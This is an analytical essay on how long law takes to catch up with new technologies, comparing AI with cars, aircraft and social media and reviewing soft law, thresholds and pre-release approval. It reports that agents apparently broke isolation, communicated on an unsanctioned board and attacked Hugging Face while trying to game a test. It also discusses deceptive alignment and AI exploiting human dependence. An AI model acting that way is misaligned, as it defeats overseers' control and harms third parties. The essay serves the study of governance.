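| December 2026 | EU ban on non-consensual sexual images applies | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 |

When the Commission made its proposal, a language model could write a few plausible paragraphs. By late 2026, AI agents often completed programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The high-risk duties will take effect at least a year after that.

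A new model does not automatically make a law obsolete. The act's duty to test a model and reduce its risks applied to GPT-5 and applies to its successors without amendment, because legislators wrote it in general terms and required developers to use up-to-date testing methods. The parts of the act that became outdated were more specific. Its original categories did not cover general-purpose models, and its list of banned practices did not mention fake sexual images.

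Rapid progress causes more problems after a law is adopted, when the work is slower. Engineers have to agree on standards, governments have to set up authorities, and the AI Office has to recruit people who can examine a model before its developer replaces it. Most of the EU's delay on the high-risk rules arose at this stage. Legislators chose the long gap between the duties on models and the power to enforce them when they set both dates in 2024.

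### The six dates for general-purpose AI

The date of the first serious harm depends on the kind of harm counted. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the case became national news. The cause of such a death is hard to establish, as it is in cases involving social media. The attack on Hugging Face is a clearer example of harm from AI acting outside human control.

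| Event | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| First practical use | June 2020 (developers get access to GPT-3) |
| Wide use | about February 2024 among American adults |
| First widely recognised serious harm | October 2024 (Florida lawsuit); July 2026 for loss of control (Hugging Face) |
| First binding rule aimed at the technology | August 2023 (China) |
| Application of a comprehensive regime | incomplete; EU duties on models from August 2025, on high-risk uses from December 2027 and on AI in regulated products from August 2028 |
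| First evidence that the regime works | none clear |

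## Why some rules came sooner than others

The table below brings together the six dates for each case, with the place in brackets where the rules come from different governments.

| Case | First practical use | Wide use | First widely recognised serious harm | First binding rule | Comprehensive regime applies | First evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US) | late 1890s | about 1920 | December 1924 | 1901 | January 1968 | about 1976, disputed |
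| Aircraft (US) | January 1914 | late 1960s | September 1908 | 1911 | July 1927 | 1930s |
| Recombinant DNA | 1982 | about 1983 | none from laboratory work | February 1977 (Cambridge, Massachusetts) | October 1991 (Europe) | none clear |
| Social media | 1997 | about 2008 | November 2007 | October 2017 (Germany) | February 2024 (EU) | none clear |
| Cloud computing in finance | 2006 | late 2010s | October 2025 | January 2023 (EU) | January 2025 (EU) | none clear |
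| General-purpose AI | June 2020 | February 2024 | October 2024 | August 2023 (China) | August 2025 for models, August 2028 for the last high-risk rules (EU) | none clear |

Three intervals follow from these dates.

| Case | First use to first binding rule | Wide use to comprehensive regime | Recognised harm to comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | about 5 years | about 48 years | 43 years |
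| Aircraft | rule came about 3 years earlier | regime came about 40 years earlier | almost 19 years |
| Recombinant DNA | rule came about 5 years earlier | about 8 years | no such harm |
| Social media | about 20 years | about 16 years | about 16 years |
| Cloud computing in finance | about 17 years | about 7 years | regime came 9 months earlier |
| General-purpose AI | 3 years 2 months | 1½ to 4½ years | under 1 year to nearly 4 years |

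The lower figures for AI cover the time up to the EU's duties on AI models. The higher figures cover the time up to the last of its rules for high-risk AI, so they are correct only if the EU keeps to its timetable.

The first binding rule came anywhere from five years before a technology's first use to 20 years after it. Comprehensive regimes began anywhere from 40 years before wide use to 48 years after it, and from nine months before the first recognised harm to 43 years after it. Averaging a column would be misleading because the early rules for aircraft would offset the late ones for cars.

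Six cases are enough to refute the claim that law always lags, but not to show how long a typical lag is. All six are important technologies that attracted special rules, so the sample leaves out inventions that never needed any and dangers that legislators ignored. Some lags also look short because they are measured by whichever government acted first. The United States, for example, still has no comprehensive rules for social media, 19 years after the news of Megan Meier's death.

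Early rules can also be bad. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Washington University Law Review, 2026) compares California's vetoed AI bill with older laws that failed to prevent the expected harm or had damaging side effects.

### Why popular tables give longer lags

Some widely repeated estimates of the lag are much longer. Longterm Wiki's *Institutional Adaptation Speed Model* gives lags of 60 to 70 years for cars, 30 to 40 for aviation, 20 to 30 for nuclear power and the internet, and 15 to 20 for social media. It measures from the "first major impact" to the "first comprehensive regulation", but defines neither term and gives no source for the dates.

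The figure for social media is close to the 16 years above. The figure for cars is longer mainly because the count starts in the 1900s, when few people had a car. For aviation, the page puts the first comprehensive regulation in the 1950s or 1960s, without counting the certificates that American aircraft and pilots needed from 1927. A reader's comment on *Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of notes from 2013, gives 17 to 23 years for aviation, counting from the Wright brothers' flight to the first British, Soviet and American rules.

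Longterm Wiki's figures are even less precise because it rounds dates to decades. Its dates for cars would fit a lag of anywhere from 51 years (an impact in 1909 and a law in 1960) to 79 years (an impact in 1900 and a law in 1979). The page also concludes that faster technologies create longer gaps, but the lags it lists fall from 60–70 years for cars to 15–20 years for social media.

### Six explanations and their exceptions

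Many people think lawmakers act only after a visible disaster, and Kaal, in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity*, lists the need for a crisis among the causes of the pacing problem. Aviation and coal mining fit this pattern. Congress put air traffic under a single agency 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision, and it passed a coal mine safety act within about a year of a 1968 explosion that killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia. The federal Bureau of Mines had typically proposed three or four rules a year, but Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, counted 44 proposals from 1970 to 1972. Emergencies also let agencies skip steps, and GAO found that agencies expedited 55 rules in response to COVID-19.

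Cars and recombinant DNA are exceptions to the pattern in which rules soon follow serious harm. Road deaths had reached 40,000 a year by 1937, three decades before the first design standards, but they happened in separate crashes that most people blamed on drivers. NIH, by contrast, wrote detailed guidelines for recombinant DNA before the technology had hurt anyone.

An industry that wants rules can speed them up, as aviation businesses did in the 1920s. Car manufacturers also lobbied for a national motoring law before 1910, but Congress never passed one. Their campaign faded as state laws became more alike, while airlines had no such alternative to federal rules.

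A government can supervise a few organisations more easily than many, but that doesn't make it decide to regulate them sooner. Having few organisations to supervise helped NIH oversee recombinant DNA research, and NIH funded most of the laboratories that could do the experiments. Three companies dominate cloud computing, but rules for it did not come early.

An agency that already has legal power can move fast. China's internet regulator had rules for chatbots in force eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. But the American car safety regulator also had the power it needed, and airbags still took 29 years. One difference may be whether the legislature orders a rule or merely allows it. Researchers writing in The Regulatory Review studied laws that gave new rulemaking powers to the Interior Department, which manages much of America's public land. The median time to a draft was just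 over a year when Congress required the department to write a rule, but many years when Congress only allowed it to.

*Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, a study of American rules with statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2012, notes that agencies regularly miss these deadlines and sometimes never issue the rule. It treats timing as a management decision that depends on the agency's capacity and on whether the rule is politically feasible. If managers choose when to issue rules, some delay is deliberate, though the political scientist Potter notes that people usually blame delay on procedure or incompetence.

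Britain could easily ban reproductive cloning because people agreed it was harmful, and it did so 19 days after a court found a gap in the law. Americans in the 1920s also agreed that too many people were dying on the roads, but they blamed drivers, so they got traffic laws and driving tests.

Public and commercial reliance on a technology can make it harder to regulate, but does not always do so. The Bridge (2018), a policy publication, argued that policymakers find it extremely hard to take a technology away once people see how it improves their lives. Social media is consistent with this, since most Australian children under 16 were still using the restricted platforms months after the age limit took effect. But 79 per cent of American families owned a car by 1965, and the House passed the safety bill, which did not require anyone to drive less, with no votes against it.

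Banks' reliance on cloud providers helped bring about new rules because regulators feared the effects of an outage. But EU legislators decided against capping that reliance. In these cases, reliance on a technology was a much bigger obstacle to rules that would restrict its use than to rules that would make it safer.

### Has American rulemaking slowed down?

The theory of ossification predicts delays like the long dispute over airbags. Scholars usually date the slowdown in rulemaking to the 1970s, but several researchers have tested the theory and doubt it.

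Yackee and Yackee traced 2,718 rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990. The department took no more than a year to finish about 90 per cent of the rules that it proposed before 1976 and later completed. For those it proposed from 1976 on, it finished 65 per cent within a year and needed about two years to reach 90 per cent. But it also issued over 50 per cent more rules a year in the later period, and it completed 88 per cent of its proposals, compared with 89 per cent in the earlier period. Fewer than 1 per cent of its rules took five years or more.

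Some of the extra time went into explaining the rules. At the National Park Service, part of the Interior Department, the average proposed rule grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and the average final rule grew from 849 to 4,014.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an earlier paper by Yackee and Yackee that covered the non-routine rules of every federal agency over nearly two decades and cast doubt on ossification. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules in which White House review had almost no connection with how long a rule took. It also cites a 2000 study of 71 cases in which courts sent rules back to agencies. The study found that these rulings did not significantly hinder the agencies in pursuing their goals.

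Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that Yackee and Yackee had tested the wrong rules. Agencies issue thousands of rules a year, most of them uncontroversial, and in Pierce's view ossification affects only the hundred or so with high stakes. Yackee and Yackee had also measured time only from the published proposal. A study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution found that the agency spent an average of four years preparing a proposal and a year and a half turning it into a final rule. Pierce used that ratio to suggest that most of the Interior Department's rules had taken six to eight years in total. This estimate is speculative, because rules on toxic air pollution are probably much harder to write than the department's typical rule.

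Pierce mainly blames the courts for slow rulemaking, and was dismayed by the Supreme Court's 1983 decision on airbags. Many people thought it endorsed judges' demands for a detailed justification of every major rule. Such a justification can run to hundreds of pages. Pierce contrasts this with the regulation of steamboats, whose boilers often exploded in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1852 Congress created a board to write safety rules and gave federal courts no power to review them. Within five years, by Pierce's account, the board had done everything needed to make explosions less common. But strict court review can also protect a safety rule from repeal, as it did in the airbag case.

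Neither side had the data to settle the question. Pierce conceded that nobody had systematically measured a large set of high-stakes rules. Public Citizen's later count partly fills that gap, though its start dates are uncertain. Febrizio (2022) finds that agencies now issue fewer but larger rules, so the number of rules is also a poor measure of how much agencies do.

The older studies also predate recent changes. In *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, Revesz (2025) describes Supreme Court decisions that weakened agencies' legal position, lawsuits by state attorneys general from the opposing party, and new administrations that undo their predecessors' rules. Under President Biden, Revesz ran the White House office that reviews regulations. Agencies responded partly by publishing important rules earlier in the president's final year, so political pressure can also speed up rulemaking.

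Ossification plausibly explains part of the delay over airbags. It can't explain most of the 43 years between Hoover's conference and the first design standards, because for almost all of that time no agency had the power to write them.

### Whether lags are shrinking

The lag from wide use to a comprehensive regime was 48 years for cars and 16 for social media, and it will be four and a half for AI if the EU keeps to its timetable. Aircraft don't fit this apparent trend toward shorter lags, and the lag from first use to first binding rule shows no clear trend. Recent technologies also haven't existed long enough to have long lags, and the table leaves out those that still have no rules.

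Officials have not clearly become faster at writing laws either. EU laws took about as long in the 2019–2024 term as in the previous one, and Public Citizen found that American rulemaking was getting slower.

However, people now adopt technologies much faster. Cars took more than two decades to go from first use to wide use, social media about 11 years and AI less than four. Even if a government acts as quickly after first use as it did in the past, many more people will already rely on the technology.

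Products may also change faster than rules. Kaal argues that new products often make a regulation obsolete before it is final. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*, traditional safety standards are unlikely to suit a rapidly changing technology, because regulators must gather engineering evidence and consult the public before setting them.

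The number of product generations that pass during the lag is a rough measure of this problem. Longterm Wiki estimates that AI makes a major jump in capability every 6 to 18 months. At that rate, two to five jumps occurred in the 32 months between ChatGPT's release and the start of the EU's duties on models, and three to ten will occur in the 60 months between that release and the EU's first rules for high-risk systems.

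If an AI generation lasts a year, cars still had the longer lag when counted in generations. Measured in years from wide use, the lag for cars was 32 times as long as the lag for AI up to the duties on models. A car generation would therefore have to last more than 32 years for AI's lag to be longer, and manufacturers brought out new models far more often than that. Even if AI's lag is measured to the last high-risk rules, a car generation would have to last more than a decade.

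But some technologies change more between generations than others. A car built in 1967 was much better than one built in 1920, but crashes still injured people in much the same ways. AI changed far more in the five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and legislators had to widen the act twice.

### What AI shares with the fast and slow cases

The notes from 2013 estimated that governments respond to new technology on roughly the timescale of political cycles, and inferred that AI could advance for half a decade or more without meaningful political control. The EU gained its enforcement powers just over six years after developers got access to GPT-3, close to that estimate, but China acted in about half the time.

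AI shares several features with the cases where rules came quickly. A few companies develop the most advanced models, much as a few laboratories once did recombinant DNA research. Regulators in China and Italy, and the American Commerce Department, already had powers they could use. Developers have also accepted some rules, or at least said they have. Most of the large ones signed the EU's code for general-purpose models, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations signed a separate voluntary transparency code, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content.

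The attack on Hugging Face was a visible AI incident, but it came too late to explain the EU's powers. It also showed that officials had trouble seeing the problem for themselves, as they had with cars and social media. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

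The features of the slow cases matter most for organisations that use AI. These organisations far outnumber AI developers, and national authorities will have to supervise many of them. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU countries had told the Commission which office would be their contact point. People also disagree about the harm, and critics such as Raposo think the EU already demands too much.

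Rules for developers therefore have more of the advantages that sped up other rules, while a limit on how much customers may depend on AI would have few. Such a limit would apply to organisations that benefit from the technology and mostly haven't been harmed by it, and in most industries no agency has clear power to impose it. Even in banking, where supervisors already had strong powers, EU legislators did not set such a limit.

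## Attempts to shorten the lag

Governments can shorten regulatory lag by skipping a stage of lawmaking, doing it in advance, or giving it to someone who can do it faster. They have tested some of the five proposals below far more than others.

| Proposal | How it saves time | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft law | nobody has to pass a law | companies can withdraw their promises | researchers followed NIH's guidelines; AI companies' record is mixed |
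| Broad powers for an agency | the agency updates details without the legislature | less democratic control, and the agency may not act | a long record, from five weeks (circuit breakers) to 29 years (airbags) |
| Threshold rules | legislators settle the duties in advance | the measurement goes out of date | one major test for AI, in the EU |
| Licensed private regulators | specialists write the technical rules | companies may choose a lenient regulator | untried for AI |
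| Approval before release | officials check a product before the public uses it | useful products have to wait | a long record in aviation; improvised for AI |

### Soft law

Marchant, who helped to name the pacing problem, argues in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that soft law is the best answer to it and that waiting for legislation would be irresponsible. His example is nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Around 2006 some experts insisted that only binding rules could govern it, but 15 years later the United States still had none specific to it. A professional body or group of companies can publish a soft-law code without waiting for a parliament, apply it in several countries and drop it if it fails.

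Soft law's weak point is enforcement. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Marchant found that programmes worked better when someone could enforce them indirectly and people saw them as legitimate. Top journals, for example, publish stem cell research only if the scientists show that they followed agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a code. NIH had similar power over recombinant DNA research because it could withdraw a university's grants.

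Marchant expects AI to be harder to govern through voluntary standards. Companies readily follow a standard that makes their products work together or improves their reputation, but they have less reason to follow one that cuts their profits, such as a rule against manipulating users.

### What AI companies promised

On 21 July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, seven AI companies agreed with the White House to test their systems' security and share information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). California's SB 53 did not take effect until almost two and a half years later.

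In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and release. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the policy the first framework of its kind and count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

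Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company's staff to build better software for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons. The company began using the stricter safeguards in May 2025.

Legislators also borrowed from these frameworks. Anthropic says the frameworks helped shape SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, and Williams and Freund agree. This is good evidence for Marchant's claim that soft law often leads to binding rules. But California's legislators copied only part of the idea, because SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety plan but does not set a level of danger at which they must stop.

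### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that no longer commits it to pausing. It promised to keep its existing safeguards whatever its competitors did. Tougher measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also began publishing safety goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments, and promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

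Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. It also complained that governments had acted slowly, and it had found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Even a developer with full access to its own models therefore had what Liu calls an observational lag.

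Anthropic's promise had always been weaker than it looked. Its 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and a later version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent protection. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could also revise the policy whenever it liked, although many readers thought the company had bound itself.

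In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic changed its requirements when they were inconvenient. Williams and Freund also disliked the new version of the policy at first. They came to think that admitting the limits was better than keeping a promise the company would probably have broken, though they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

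Soft law led Anthropic to adopt manageable safeguards about seven months before SB 53 began to require a safety plan. But Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise before it had to decide whether to keep it. Its main reason was the fear of falling behind other developers. This is also an argument for binding rules, because a rule that stopped every developer at the same point would remove that fear. Williams and Freund think the company should campaign harder for such rules.

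### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The government announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

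Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* sets out the commitments from a White House statement. Each company must monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team must check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor must assess it, and an independent committee of the company's board must review the results.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a first board committee review by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no date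 by which they must finish. (Stan lists SpaceX in place of xAI.)

If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have auditors less than six months after the Hugging Face attack and a year before Illinois's compulsory audits begin. But the accord, unlike the Illinois requirement, is not legally binding.

The accord could lead to a statute or take the place of one. It mentions possible future laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". However, Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is deadlocked. Marchant observes that companies often accept soft law to avoid formal regulation, so an accord that seems to work could delay a law.

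Some developers have asked for legislation. In June 2026 OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposed a national system that would build on the voluntary commitments. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that the proposal would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

### Letting an agency update the details

A legislature can pass a general law once and let an agency fill in the details and change them later. This removes the legislature's part of the lag but leaves the agency's rulemaking time, which averaged about four years in GAO's sample of significant American rules. How well this works depends heavily on whether the agency wants to act and can defend its decision in court, as the contrast between the SEC's circuit breakers and the airbag rule shows.

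Reuel and Undheim propose a more ambitious version called adaptive governance, which they take from environmental management. Regulators would set binding minimum standards based on what they currently know, monitor the results and revise the standards as they learn. Reuel and Undheim think soft law can help test such rules but is not enough on its own. They acknowledge that companies find it hard to plan around changing rules, that the companies with the most expertise may end up steering the regulator, and that officials would make choices voters might expect their elected representatives to make.

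An agency can use the same power to loosen rules. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the EU's 2026 amendment requires the Commission to decide by 2 August 2027 where to limit the duties on AI in certain regulated products because other EU laws already give equal protection.

### Rules with a threshold

A threshold rule specifies in advance what must happen when a measurement passes a certain level. Legislators can debate the requirement before anyone needs it, and it then applies without another vote. Liu proposes similar triggers for robots, based on mandatory reports of where companies use them.

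The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, but developers plan it in advance, so they know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. If it will, they must tell the AI Office within two weeks, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The EU's legislators expected the threshold to misclassify some models. A developer can try to show that its model is safe despite its size (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also add models that the threshold misses, using criteria such as the number of users or the model's access to tools (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). *Article 51* (European Commission) requires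 the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, which does not need a new law.

Even so, many people considered the threshold outdated by July 2025. Legislators had chosen it in 2023, when outsiders estimated that training GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models, had taken roughly that much computation. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025 on changing it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission's research centre published studies on the subject in October.

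Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Legislators had made it possible to change the threshold without a new law, but officials could still put off the decision.

A fixed threshold becomes over-inclusive as computing gets cheaper, because it starts to cover models that are no longer exceptional. It can also be under-inclusive if better methods let a developer train a dangerous model with less computation. Reuel and Undheim warn that companies may deliberately keep models just below the limit. The legal research institute LawAI calls it "governance misspecification" when a rule's wording no longer matches its purpose. Complaints about the EU threshold have mostly concerned over-inclusion,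 which burdens developers but does not leave the public unprotected.

Regulators could measure models' dangerous abilities directly. Under Trump's June 2026 order, agencies must create classified tests of models' hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Such tests should track the danger more closely than a count of arithmetic operations does. But outsiders cannot check whether a classified threshold is still sensible, and Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that officials will sometimes be unsure whether a model has crossed it.

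### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a new industry of private regulators. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license regulators that could show they achieved those results, and audit them afterwards. Companies that build or use AI would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could write detailed rules, inspect its customers and penalise violations.

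A private regulator for banks might build software that regularly samples each bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems handled them. Hadfield and Clark think governments are unlikely to develop such tools themselves. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper or better methods, and the government would not need a new rule each time the technology changed. The same regulator could also work in several countries, with a licence from each.

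Governments often leave technical standards to industry bodies, but some of the decisions in those standards are political, such as how much unfairness to accept in return for efficiency. To avoid this problem, Hadfield and Clark propose that elected governments make the political decisions and private regulators work out how to carry them out.

Under Hadfield and Clark's plan for licensed, independent regulators, companies might choose the most lenient one. The government would have to notice and withdraw that regulator's licence, which takes some of the expertise the plan is meant to supply. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed what can happen when officials leave too much checking to others, although Boeing's own employees did that checking, not independent regulators.

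Clark works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in how governments regulate AI. He and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019 and accept that it will not suit every situation. Outside auditors under the White House accord and the Illinois law will do part of the job but will not write the rules. There may also be too few qualified organisations to license. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argues that broader outside review of its risk reports is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it.

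### Approval before release

When a technology needs approval before release, the company has to wait for a slow regulator. Aircraft certification shows that this approach can work for a complex technology when officials know what to test.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 introduced a mild version for AI, a voluntary review of up to 30 days. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, but Trump withdrew it in May over concerns about competition with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). A month is enough for many automated tests, but probably not for the kind of laboratory trial Anthropic supported.

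The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls imposed on Anthropic ten days later amount to a threat against every future model and make the review voluntary in name only.

The US government finished its AI framework in August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. By contrast, Britain published its 1919 aviation rules in an official gazette, where any manufacturer could read which tests an aircraft had to pass.

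Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule to prevent such attacks would have to apply while developers were still training and testing.

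## Would rules arrive before AI dependence could be exploited?

Even a slow-moving limit on how much organisations may depend on AI might arrive in time if dependence grows slowly enough. The optimistic argument has five premises:

1. Organisations come to depend on AI gradually.
2. Officials notice the dependence while it is still growing.
3. Legislators or agencies respond with binding rules after about the usual lag.
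4. The rules reduce the dependence.
5. All of this happens before a misaligned AI system is able to exploit it.

A system can exploit dependence once the people who could switch it off can't do without the function it performs. The argument depends on all five premises, but they affect one another. For example, quick lawmaking can make up for noticing the problem late, and a rule that arrives before an organisation has given up its old staff and software has much less dependence to reduce.

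### Use of AI and dependence on it

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. A new AI method has little effect until somebody builds a product with it and organisations change how they work. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

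Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

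The main reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect much faster progress. They consider the sepsis tool a relic of the 2010s, when a hospital had to buy such software, install it and train its doctors. A doctor can start using a chatbot without asking anyone. They cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argue that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption.

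Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that even in medicine most tasks are mundane. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Estimates range from 12 to 76 per cent, so the wording of the question evidently matters a great deal.

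Official American surveys give a broader picture. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, measures AI use by firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares firms with individuals.

| Who uses AI | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, in at least one business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
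| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Very large firms in information, professional services and finance | November 2025 to January 2026 | 50–60% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Individuals, for work (generative AI) | November 2025 | about 41% | Allen |
| Government employees, daily or several times a week | 2025 | 51% | AI Futures Project |

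Firms and individuals seem to give very different answers about AI use at work, but giving large firms more weight removes more than half of the gap. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from people who use chatbots at work even though their employer has not adopted AI.

Firms' use of AI is growing steadily. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 per cent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months. Such forecasts have been fairly reliable. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June matched their plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). Part of the later rise comes from a change in the Census Bureau's survey, which since November 2025 has asked about AI in any business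 function, not only in producing goods or services.

These figures support the claim that AI is spreading gradually, at least among firms. They are weak evidence about dependence, because they don't show what would happen if the AI disappeared. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of firms using AI use it in three or fewer functions, most often in sales. But a firm that uses AI in one function may depend on it more than a firm that uses it in ten, if only the second has kept people who can do the work without it. A firm can therefore adopt AI slowly for years and become dependent on it the day the old team leaves.

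In June 2026, the American government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, which was an accidental, partial test of losing access to AI. Customers still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if they lost AI altogether.

Average AI adoption across the economy may also be the wrong measure, because in the AI Futures Project's account the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers in 2025. Contract size doesn't measure dependence either, but a misaligned system could exploit dependence even if only one of its customers was an organization that governments could not allow to fail.

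### Why officials might not notice

Official statistics were not designed to detect dependence. Liu points out that the usual figures on industrial robots count machines per 10,000 factory workers but don't show which tasks they have taken over. Surveys of AI use similarly leave out whether anyone could still do the work without AI, which a regulator also needs to know.

Economic success could hide the problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which the economy grows, crime falls and public services improve while AI systems make a growing share of decisions. People might be richer but have less influence over what happens to them. An official who watched only growth, crime and public satisfaction would see no reason to act.

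Rules usually follow visible harm, and a misaligned AI system might cause none for a long time. Depending on the system hurts no one while it works. The system may also have a reason to work well, since it can pursue its own goals only while people keep it running, and they would correct or replace it if it obviously failed. Researchers call the extreme version deceptive alignment, where a system appears to share its developers' aims during testing but acts against them once it has enough power.

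Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it important work.

This kind of trial catches systems that misbehave openly. It is less useful against a system that behaves well only because people are testing it, and repeated trials might even favour such systems by removing the others. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers already test for it, they can examine a model's internal workings, and better AI also improves the tools for detecting it. The disagreement is therefore about whether detection will keep up with deception. The cases that developers have caught don't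 show whether it will, because nobody knows how many they missed.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI called its models' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

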